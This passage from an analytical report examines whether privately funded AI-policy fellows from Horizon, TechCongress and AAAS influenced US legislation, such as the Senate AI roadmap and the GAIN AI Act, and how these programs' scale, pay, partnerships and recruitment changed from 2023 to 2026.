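By June 2026 the leading House proposal took a different approach. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft that would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. These are serious obligations, but as described, the draft would not require a company to get the government's permission before building or releasing a model.

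The government came closest to licensing that month, without any new law from Congress. President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. His administration used export controls to force Anthropic, one of the companies that licensing was supposed to protect, to take two models off the public market. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic at the end of the month. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had attacked the effective altruist donors, so it is hard to credit their fellows with these actions.

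The fellow may have influenced the 2023 plan, but the plan's failure limits how much that influence could have mattered, unless the plan changed what other lawmakers later proposed. There is little evidence on whether it did.

### The Senate's AI roadmap

The roadmap is a better test of the critics' fears because it came from the four senators at the center of Politico's report. Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published the 31-page plan for the Senate's committees on May 15, 2024. All of them except Schumer had hosted Horizon fellows. If fellows had steered the group toward long-term risk, the plan would be a natural place to see it.

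The most prominent recommendation was more funding. The senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense, and Schumer said a similar amount could go to defense, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). They also backed the CREATE AI Act, sponsored by Heinrich and Rounds. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* called the plan light on specific regulation. The Kelly fellow's summary lists research funding first, followed by workforce training, case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, and protection of elections.

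The industry was pleased with the recommendations. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 and said many matched the Chamber's own, including funding for a national AI research resource, which the Chamber had recommended the previous September. Companies could also make their case through the chief executives they sent to the forums, so they had little need of the AAAS fellows they had helped fund.

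Venkatasubramanian told Fortune (2024) that he had joined the discussions in good faith, despite worrying that industry would capture them, and felt "betrayed." Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, called the plan "too flimsy to protect our values." The complaints in *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) are again the emphasis on innovation and the lack of detail.

In 2023 Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of catastrophe would displace rules on present harms. The roadmap did largely omit those rules, but spending to keep the United States ahead in AI took their place. The talk of catastrophe is unlikely to have used up time that would otherwise have gone to bias and privacy, since most of the forums dealt with present uses of AI. Business pressure, competition with China and the difficulty of getting 60 senators to agree on any regulation explain the result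 more simply.

None of this shows what the fellows in the three offices wrote or said. They may have argued unsuccessfully for a stronger section on risk, or worked on the research funding, which would suit most scientists.

The roadmap did not bind the committees. Asked a week before its release whether Congress would pass a big bill regulating AI, Young answered, "Not in the really near term," according to The Washington Times (2024). The AI measures that the Kelly fellow listed as law by February 2026 do not include the CREATE AI Act.

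Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since ChatGPT's release went through the annual defense bill. This probably reduces the influence of fellows in personal offices, because those offices can write amendments, but the leaders of the two chambers and a few committees decide what stays in the final bill.

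### The GAIN AI Act

In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. His office had hosted a Horizon fellow. When the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, the office did not respond.

The Examiner reported that while the fellow was there, and before the bill existed, Banks's office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren on letters that raised concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. A fellow who helped write those letters may have helped make chips a priority for Banks, and that influence could have outlasted the placement. Alternatively, Banks may have seen China as the main threat, chosen the subject himself, and asked for a fellow who could help. The Examiner's account does not show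 whether the fellow was still in the office when Banks's staff drafted the bill.

Much larger groups then fought over the bill. Microsoft, Amazon, China hawks and AI safety advocates supported it, while Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the White House opposed it. By late September Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate kept it in the defense bill, which passed 77 to 20 in October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). But the House version did not include it, and in December lawmakers left it out of the final text. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for Nvidia.

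The Office of Senator Jim Banks says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the Commerce Department put the bill's "core principles" into its January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, though Banks, as the sponsor, has an obvious reason to claim credit. He then wrote a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would keep the most advanced chips out of China for 18 months.

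Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the successor in the next defense bill and had the consent of the last committee chairman they needed. It was not yet law. President Trump had repeatedly supported keeping those chips from China, and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive that autumn had turned many members against the company. With the president and both parties' leaders on the same side, a former fellow probably contributed almost nothing to its passage.

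A fellow could have had the most influence in this case, because the policy came from the host office and will probably become law in some form. But that influence would have come at the beginning, when the office was choosing its subject, which is the stage that left the least evidence.

### Scale

Congress and its agencies employ more than 17,000 people, according to Kao and Ji, although that number includes police and clerks. Horizon had made 15 congressional placements by November 2025, fewer than one per thousand jobs. TechCongress (2026) started 16 fellows in January 2026, and the Kelly fellow put the number of AAAS congressional fellows at 36. Even if all these fellows had worked in Congress at once, they would have made up about 0.4% of this workforce.

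A fellow adds far more to a single office, proportionally, than to Congress's total staff. A House member may employ at most 18 full-time aides, and about a quarter of House aides work on legislation, so a full office has four or five legislative aides. One fellow increases that group by roughly a fifth and may be the only person in it who has trained an AI model. Senate offices are usually larger, but the three senators who worked with Schumer on the AI roadmap all had at least one fellow. Total staff numbers therefore understate the fellows' potential influence on AI policy, because a few offices did most of the early work on it.

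| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Meta, all federal lobbying, 2025 | $26 million |
| Google, all federal lobbying, 2025 | $16.5 million |
| Anthropic and OpenAI combined, all federal lobbying, 2025 | $6 million |
| Horizon, entire budget, 2024 | $5.2 million |
| Nvidia, against the GAIN AI Act, according to Senator Banks | $5 million |

The lobbying totals are from Transformer. The four companies together spent about nine times as much on lobbying as Horizon spent on everything, including its fellows at think tanks and agencies. This comparison is rough because the companies also lobbied on matters other than AI. If Banks is right, Nvidia spent almost as much to defeat one bill as Horizon spent in a year.

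Spending is a poor measure of how much influence each side gained. At Horizon's 2023 rates, the four AI fellows in Politico's report who were still paid by outside funders would have cost about half a million dollars a year in salary and benefits. A company could spend that much on lobbyists without placing anyone in a senator's office. Fellowships may well influence Congress more per dollar than lobbying does, but the companies had far more money. The comparison should also count Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks, some of them many times Horizon's budget, on the fellowships' side.

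### The missing records

Most documents that would show a fellow's influence are private. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so reporters cannot use it to get a senator's emails or drafts. The Senate's forms on outside pay record who paid a fellow and how much, but not which bills the fellow worked on.

For the Blumenthal–Hawley plan, the most useful records would be dated drafts showing each aide's changes and any copy of Alstott's proposal in the office's files. If the fellow had added the licensing requirement, or if the wording matched Alstott's, that would strongly support the critics' claim. For the GAIN AI Act, a list of Banks's priorities from before the fellow arrived would help more than the drafts, because the main question is who first suggested working on chips. Senators often give their papers to a library when they retire, so some of these records may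 become public, but probably decades too late to affect the current dispute.

Fellows in federal agencies are easier to study than those in Congress because the Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies. A reporter could ask the Commerce Department for memos by the Horizon fellow who researched export controls there, though the department could withhold advice given before a decision.

The programs could find out whether fellows changed policy more broadly without access to senators' internal files. According to the Kelly fellow, AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings, which left more than 50 unfilled. A researcher could compare the bills, hearings and letters of offices that got an AI fellow with those of similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one, before and after the placements. The two groups would differ somewhat because fellows choose among their offers,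 and a single year would include too few AI fellows to detect anything but a large effect. Several years of records from AAAS, TechCongress and Horizon might be enough, and the programs presumably still know which offices they turned away.

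## How the fellowships changed after 2023

Both programs at the center of Politico's reports survived the criticism. Horizon now runs several programs instead of one and will pay its most senior fellows nearly twice what it paid in 2023. AAAS made its hastily assembled AI cohort a regular part of its fellowship. Some of the changes, such as Horizon's closer ties to conservative institutions, look like responses to the critics, but most probably have other causes.

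### Horizon's growth and pay

Horizon's classes have grown fairly modestly. The first two had 15 and 20 fellows. By the summer of 2025 Horizon counted more than 85 current and former fellows, so the next two classes probably had about 25 each. The call for the 2027 class, on Binghamton University's site, gives a total of more than 100. These totals are minimums, so class sizes estimated from them are rough.

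Applications to Horizon reportedly tripled in 2025, but the number of places did not, so Horizon rejected a larger share of applicants. That gives its reviewers more say over who enters AI policy. Horizon has also reported moving more than 150 people into policy roles. It had just over 100 current and former fellows in 2026, so the larger figure presumably includes people who received career help without a placement.

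Horizon's fellowship salary rose about 8% from 2023 to 2026, to the $113,000 listed on Effective Altruism's opportunities board. It then rose 15% in one year, to $130,000 for 2027. Horizon also added a senior level for people with at least 12 years' experience, with pay starting at $190,000. The table includes the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a separate Horizon program for experienced specialists, with pay figures from Ogar (2026), *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*.

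| Horizon program | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2026 | $75,000 | $113,000 | |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2027 | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship, 2026 | | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | $250,000 or more |

Zwetsloot's aim of keeping fellows' pay in line with government salaries is still credible at $130,000 but less so at $250,000, since the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. A senior fellow who wanted to stay in government would probably have to take a pay cut.

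Horizon's senior level also fits awkwardly with the congressional rules, which allow privately funded fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. Horizon expects senior fellows to lead "workstreams" and advise senior decision-makers, and it doesn't exclude them from its congressional track. Someone with 12 years' experience may still learn a lot in a Senate office, but the educational purpose is clearer in a program like TechCongress, which Khan describes as "a master's in Congress."

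Higher pay could make fellows' finances more visible. A fellow paid $130,000 would fall below the Senate's threshold for public financial reports. A senior fellow in a Senate office would almost certainly exceed it, and the public could then see whether that person owned shares in an AI company.

Horizon now also funds people who have no placement. Its Career Accelerator is a part-time, remote program that offers mentoring, advice on applications and up to $100,000 in career funding, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* (2026). La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists the intended participants as mid-career professionals who need money to get through a transition of three to twelve months, professors or graduate students who want to do policy projects alongside their research, and policy veterans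 who are moving into AI.

The programs' best defense in 2023 was that host offices direct the fellows' work. That defense does not cover the accelerator's grants, because a participant may have no host office. The immediate conflict of interest is smaller, because the participant isn't working in a government office while being paid by Horizon. But if someone used a grant to look for work and then joined a senator's staff, the grant would not appear on the Senate's forms on outside pay, which cover only money received while working there.

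### Fellows for the executive branch

The Horizon Institute for Public Service launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026, the same month that President Trump signed an executive order on AI and a companion memorandum on national security. The order gave agencies a lot of new work. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models," the category that the order's voluntary review applies to. The Treasury Department, which had done little on AI policy six months earlier, must run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

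Agencies were also losing staff. The federal cybersecurity agency had lost about a third of its people in a year and was on its third acting director. The National Cyber Director's office, which reportedly wrote much of the order, has only a few dozen employees, and some of its AI specialists had left in the preceding weeks. Horizon's fellows would therefore partly replace people the government had recently employed directly. Ogar notes that Horizon encouraged people with government experience to apply and preferred those with security clearances.

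The original fellowship trains newcomers, while the new program looks for people who can contribute "from day one." The Intergovernmental Personnel Act may delay the new program's placements, because it requires fellows to have worked for the lending organization for 90 days. Applications closed on July 22, so a fellow Horizon hired in August could not go on loan under the Act until November. Agencies can take on fellows in other ways, and Ogar does not say which one Horizon planned to use.

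Conflict rules are stricter for fellows in agencies than for those in Congress. Horizon welcomed applicants who had led projects at AI start-ups or major technology companies, and such people often own shares in those companies. A decision about whether one company's model belongs in a regulated category is probably a "particular matter" under section 208, so a fellow with a financial stake in that company would have to stay out of it. Horizon's donors would not trigger the rule.

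Agencies will have other sources of temporary experts besides Horizon's fellows. The Office of Personnel Management has hired technologists for limited terms since 2025 through its Tech Force program, and the June order directed it to recruit more cybersecurity staff the same way. The memorandum also called for the office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. If both efforts work, agencies will have less need for people on private salaries.

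A third program from the Horizon Institute for Public Service supports scientific research and has little to do with risk. Horizon's *The “AI for Science” opportunity* announced a fellowship that sends AI engineers from industry to the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. They work on the department's Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Charles Yang of Renaissance Philanthropy, one of Horizon's partners in the program, called AI for science one of the "most exciting, unqualified goods" that could come from advanced AI. He said that when he worked at the department, laboratory directors told him their biggest constraint was a shortage of people with AI experience in industry, more than computing power or money.

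This program is good evidence against the idea that Horizon exists to spread alarm about AI. It raises a smaller question about Horizon's claim to take no policy positions. Horizon belongs to Accelerate Science Now, a network of companies and think tanks that supports a bipartisan Senate project on AI and science. Membership doesn't commit Horizon to any particular bill, but the network tries to influence what Congress does about AI.

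### Ties to conservative institutions

Horizon had Republican hosts from the start, and by November 2025 they outnumbered its Democratic hosts in Congress. The institutions involved with the program changed more. The best-known think tank hosts in its trial were Brookings, Carnegie and Georgetown's CSET. Horizon has since placed fellows at the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), and it runs a network with FAI and the Center for a New American Security.

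Of the two partners, only the Foundation for American Innovation brings in a new outlook. It is right of center, and its Zach Graves was among the people Politico quoted in 2023 who had reservations about outside-funded fellows. The Center for a New American Security was already one of the Open Philanthropy grantees that Politico described.

The Foundation for American Innovation also has its own fellowship for conservatives. It openly selects people for their outlook, while Horizon says its own selection does not do this. Critics who disliked hidden screening may find open screening easier to accept, though it also does less to mix people who disagree. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, instead has a bipartisan program in Washington. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a larger presence in the city among its main plans for 2026.

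Both parties have more routes into AI policy than they did in 2023, but most still go through privately funded organizations. A Republican office that takes a fellow depends on donors as much as a Democratic one does.

### TechCongress and the AAAS AI cohort

TechCongress has grown steadily and become less focused on AI. Khan counted nearly 140 placements by mid-2026. In 2026 TechCongress tried recruiting specialists in climate, space, criminal justice and online public services, and it plans to focus its next class on energy, government reform and science policy. This fits Moore's wariness of applicants who want to work only on AI.

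Even so, nine of the 15 fellows of 2026 have AI in their job descriptions, according to TechCongress. Their topics include the future of work, antitrust, data centers and national security. The fellow in Representative Ocasio-Cortez's office handles data centers and the ethics of AI, and a House Judiciary fellow works on antitrust and surveillance. These subjects are much closer to what Raji wanted Congress to take up than to extinction. Senator Rounds, who had two AI fellows in 2023, has another from TechCongress.

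TechCongress says that equal numbers of its fellows join Democratic and Republican offices. Of its 15 fellows in 2026, eight went to Democrats, six to Republicans, and one to the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee, a split of eight to seven if the committee is counted as Republican. Horizon fellows joined the TechCongress class for a tour of the Capitol and the event where fellows meet possible hosts, so the two programs now share part of the process of entering Congress.

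The AAAS AI cohort also continued. A neuroscientist in the 2024–25 group worked for the majority on the Senate Appropriations subcommittee that covers energy and water (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). The scientist said they were worried about AI's electricity use, bias, jobs, deepfakes and how poorly people understand the models. For 2025–26, AAAS chose six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates, and one went to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office (Wood, 2025).

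In 2023, AAAS formed the cohort within weeks of Craig Mundie's suggestion, at a time that suited his concern about Congress. AAAS has since renamed it the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and included it in the ordinary fellowship application (Vanderbilt School of Medicine, 2025). Applications for the 2026–27 round opened a year ahead, so a donor's friend could not have decided its timing in the same way.

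It is unclear who pays for the cohort now, because neither UC Santa Cruz nor Wood mentions its funders. The five AI companies that covered about 35% of the first cohort may still contribute or may have stopped, and others may have joined. The funders' identities matter more because, according to Wood, the people who interviewed the Klobuchar fellow included corporate chief technology officers and chief information officers. AAAS said in 2023 that its corporate donors could not influence who became a fellow, an assurance that would be hard to maintain if any of the interviewers worked for a donor. Wood does not name the interviewers' companies.

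### Whether the criticism caused the changes

These programs began growing before the criticism. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year Horizon had recruited its second class and AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate. Politico wrote about both programs after they were under way. Press coverage did not create the demand for people who understand AI, though the publicity may have brought Horizon some applicants.

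New programs have responded more to presidential initiatives than to press coverage. In 2024 TechCongress offered a one-time AI Safety Fellowship in federal agencies with a $190,000 stipend. TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship* describes the work as carrying out President Biden's 2023 executive order. Horizon tied its Rapid Response Fellowship to Trump's 2026 order and its science fellowship to the Genesis Mission. The organizers themselves named a presidential initiative as the reason for all three programs, which is better evidence than the timing alone, although organizers would naturally rather cite a president's order than a hostile article.

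TechCongress, which Politico treated gently in 2023, made changes similar to Horizon's, which suggests that scrutiny was not the main cause. Both started sending people to agencies and paying experienced specialists about $190,000, and TechCongress did so two years earlier. TechCongress said it would never repeat its agency program, which was meant to show agencies that they should hire such people themselves. The House had already created its own digital service after a TechCongress fellowship tested the idea in 2020.

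Horizon had already deleted the phrase about sharing Open Philanthropy's interest in long-term risk from its web page when Politico's first article appeared, so the article could not have caused the change. Bordelon's questions before publication could have prompted the deletion, but there is no evidence that they did.

Other wording changes probably owe more to the new administration. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* page is nearly identical to its AI Safety Fellowship page, with "security" in place of "safety." Applications had closed, so the change cannot have been meant to attract candidates. The section on conflicts of interest still refers to the "AI Safety Fellowship." The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI testing center in 2025. TechCongress gave no date or reason for its edit, so the link between the two changes is only a plausible guess.

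The ties to conservative institutions are the hardest change to explain. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2025, so a program that depends on offices accepting its fellows had good reason to build ties with conservatives regardless of press coverage. But conservative criticism of Horizon peaked in the same period, and partnering with a right-of-center think tank is also a sensible response to accusations of ideological bias. Either motive could explain the ties, and their timing does not distinguish between the two.

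The next Congress may help explain the earlier pattern. Horizon plans to match its 2027 fellows with hosts in April and May, about three months after the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 take their seats. If most of the congressional fellows go to Democrats that year and the conservative partnerships fade, Horizon was probably following the party in power. If the partnerships last, Horizon may have wanted them for their own sake, or it may still be worried about its critics.

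New donors could also have pushed Horizon toward the center, but this is the hardest explanation to test. Most of Horizon's 2024 income came through donor-advised funds, which hide the original donor. In the tax filings, a conservative donor who asked for a wider range of hosts would look the same as an existing supporter using a different account.

Some practices that critics objected to have hardly changed. In 2025 an effective altruist opportunities board still listed the Horizon Fellowship under "Global catastrophic risks." Horizon still recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, picks the pool that hosts choose from, and tells candidates that hosts direct the work. Scrutiny seems to have affected how the programs present themselves more than how they operate, though the evidence for that is thin.

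### How early money lasts

The 2022 trial cost Open Philanthropy about $2.9 million. If 13 of the 15 fellows stay in policy for ten years, the donor will have helped produce 130 years of work in AI and biosecurity policy at about $22,000 a year. If half of those fellows would have gone into policy anyway, each additional year cost about $44,000, still far less than a salary. The ten-year figure is a guess, since the trial ended too recently for anyone to know, but a cost this low would explain why a patient donor might prefer fellowships to almost any other grant.

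Early fellows can also influence later classes. Former fellows helped interview candidates for the AAAS cohort that started in 2025, according to Wood. TechCongress alumni teach sessions at orientation and advise new fellows on where to go. Horizon's partly humorous advice to summer interns in *Launchpad* includes a serious recommendation to favor one-on-one conversations over large events, because the other person can flag a job opening, and to start with their own office and alumni network. New Horizon fellows can turn to a community of more than 100 current and former fellows.

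About a third of that community came through the first two classes, when the organizers asked applicants to share Open Philanthropy's priorities. Those fellows have had the longest time to gain seniority and hire others. Even if Horizon had replaced every original donor by 2026, the fellows selected under those donors would still be part of the community.

This kind of influence weakens over time, though, because former fellows work for bosses with their own agendas and people change their minds. Horizon lists the Department of War, whose leadership publicly attacked effective altruism in 2026, among its alumni's employers. Either the department does not associate these staff with the movement, or it values their skills enough to overlook the connection.

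Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles after their fellowship. In an earlier evaluation, when Horizon had placed about 50 people, Founders Pledge put the figure at 100% but said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Founders Pledge had interviewed several fellows, and all of them planned to continue in public service.

These numbers come from Horizon or from an organization that raises money for it. A role "in policy" could be at a federal agency, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, or perhaps the policy team of an AI company, and the critics would view those jobs very differently. The figure might also include a person who took an agency job for six months after the fellowship and then joined OpenAI. Horizon's 2025 call, as the jobs site Rise reproduced it, referred to "dozens" of alumni. If there were 50,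 each person who left policy would change the rate by two percentage points.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reported in December 2025 that 30 of the program's 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff and that five more were joining them. Together they make up 27% of its fellows, compared with Horizon's 90%, but TechCongress was counting only jobs in Congress. By its broader measure of public service and nonprofit work, the share is about two-thirds. The post also describes all 35 as "serving as staffers," which can only be right if none of the earlier 30 has left Congress in nearly ten years, so the number working there now is probably smaller.

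A high share of fellows in policy jobs would not prove that the fellowship caused their careers, because Horizon chooses people who want to work in policy, and many of them would have done so without it. The fairest comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed out in the final round, and Horizon should have many more of those since applications tripled. If 60% of them were also in policy jobs three years later, compared with 90% of fellows, the program would account for about 30 percentage points, and the rest would reflect whom it picked.

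Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, so an outsider could check the first part by looking up where each of the first 35 works today and separating those in agencies and congressional offices from those in think tanks and companies.
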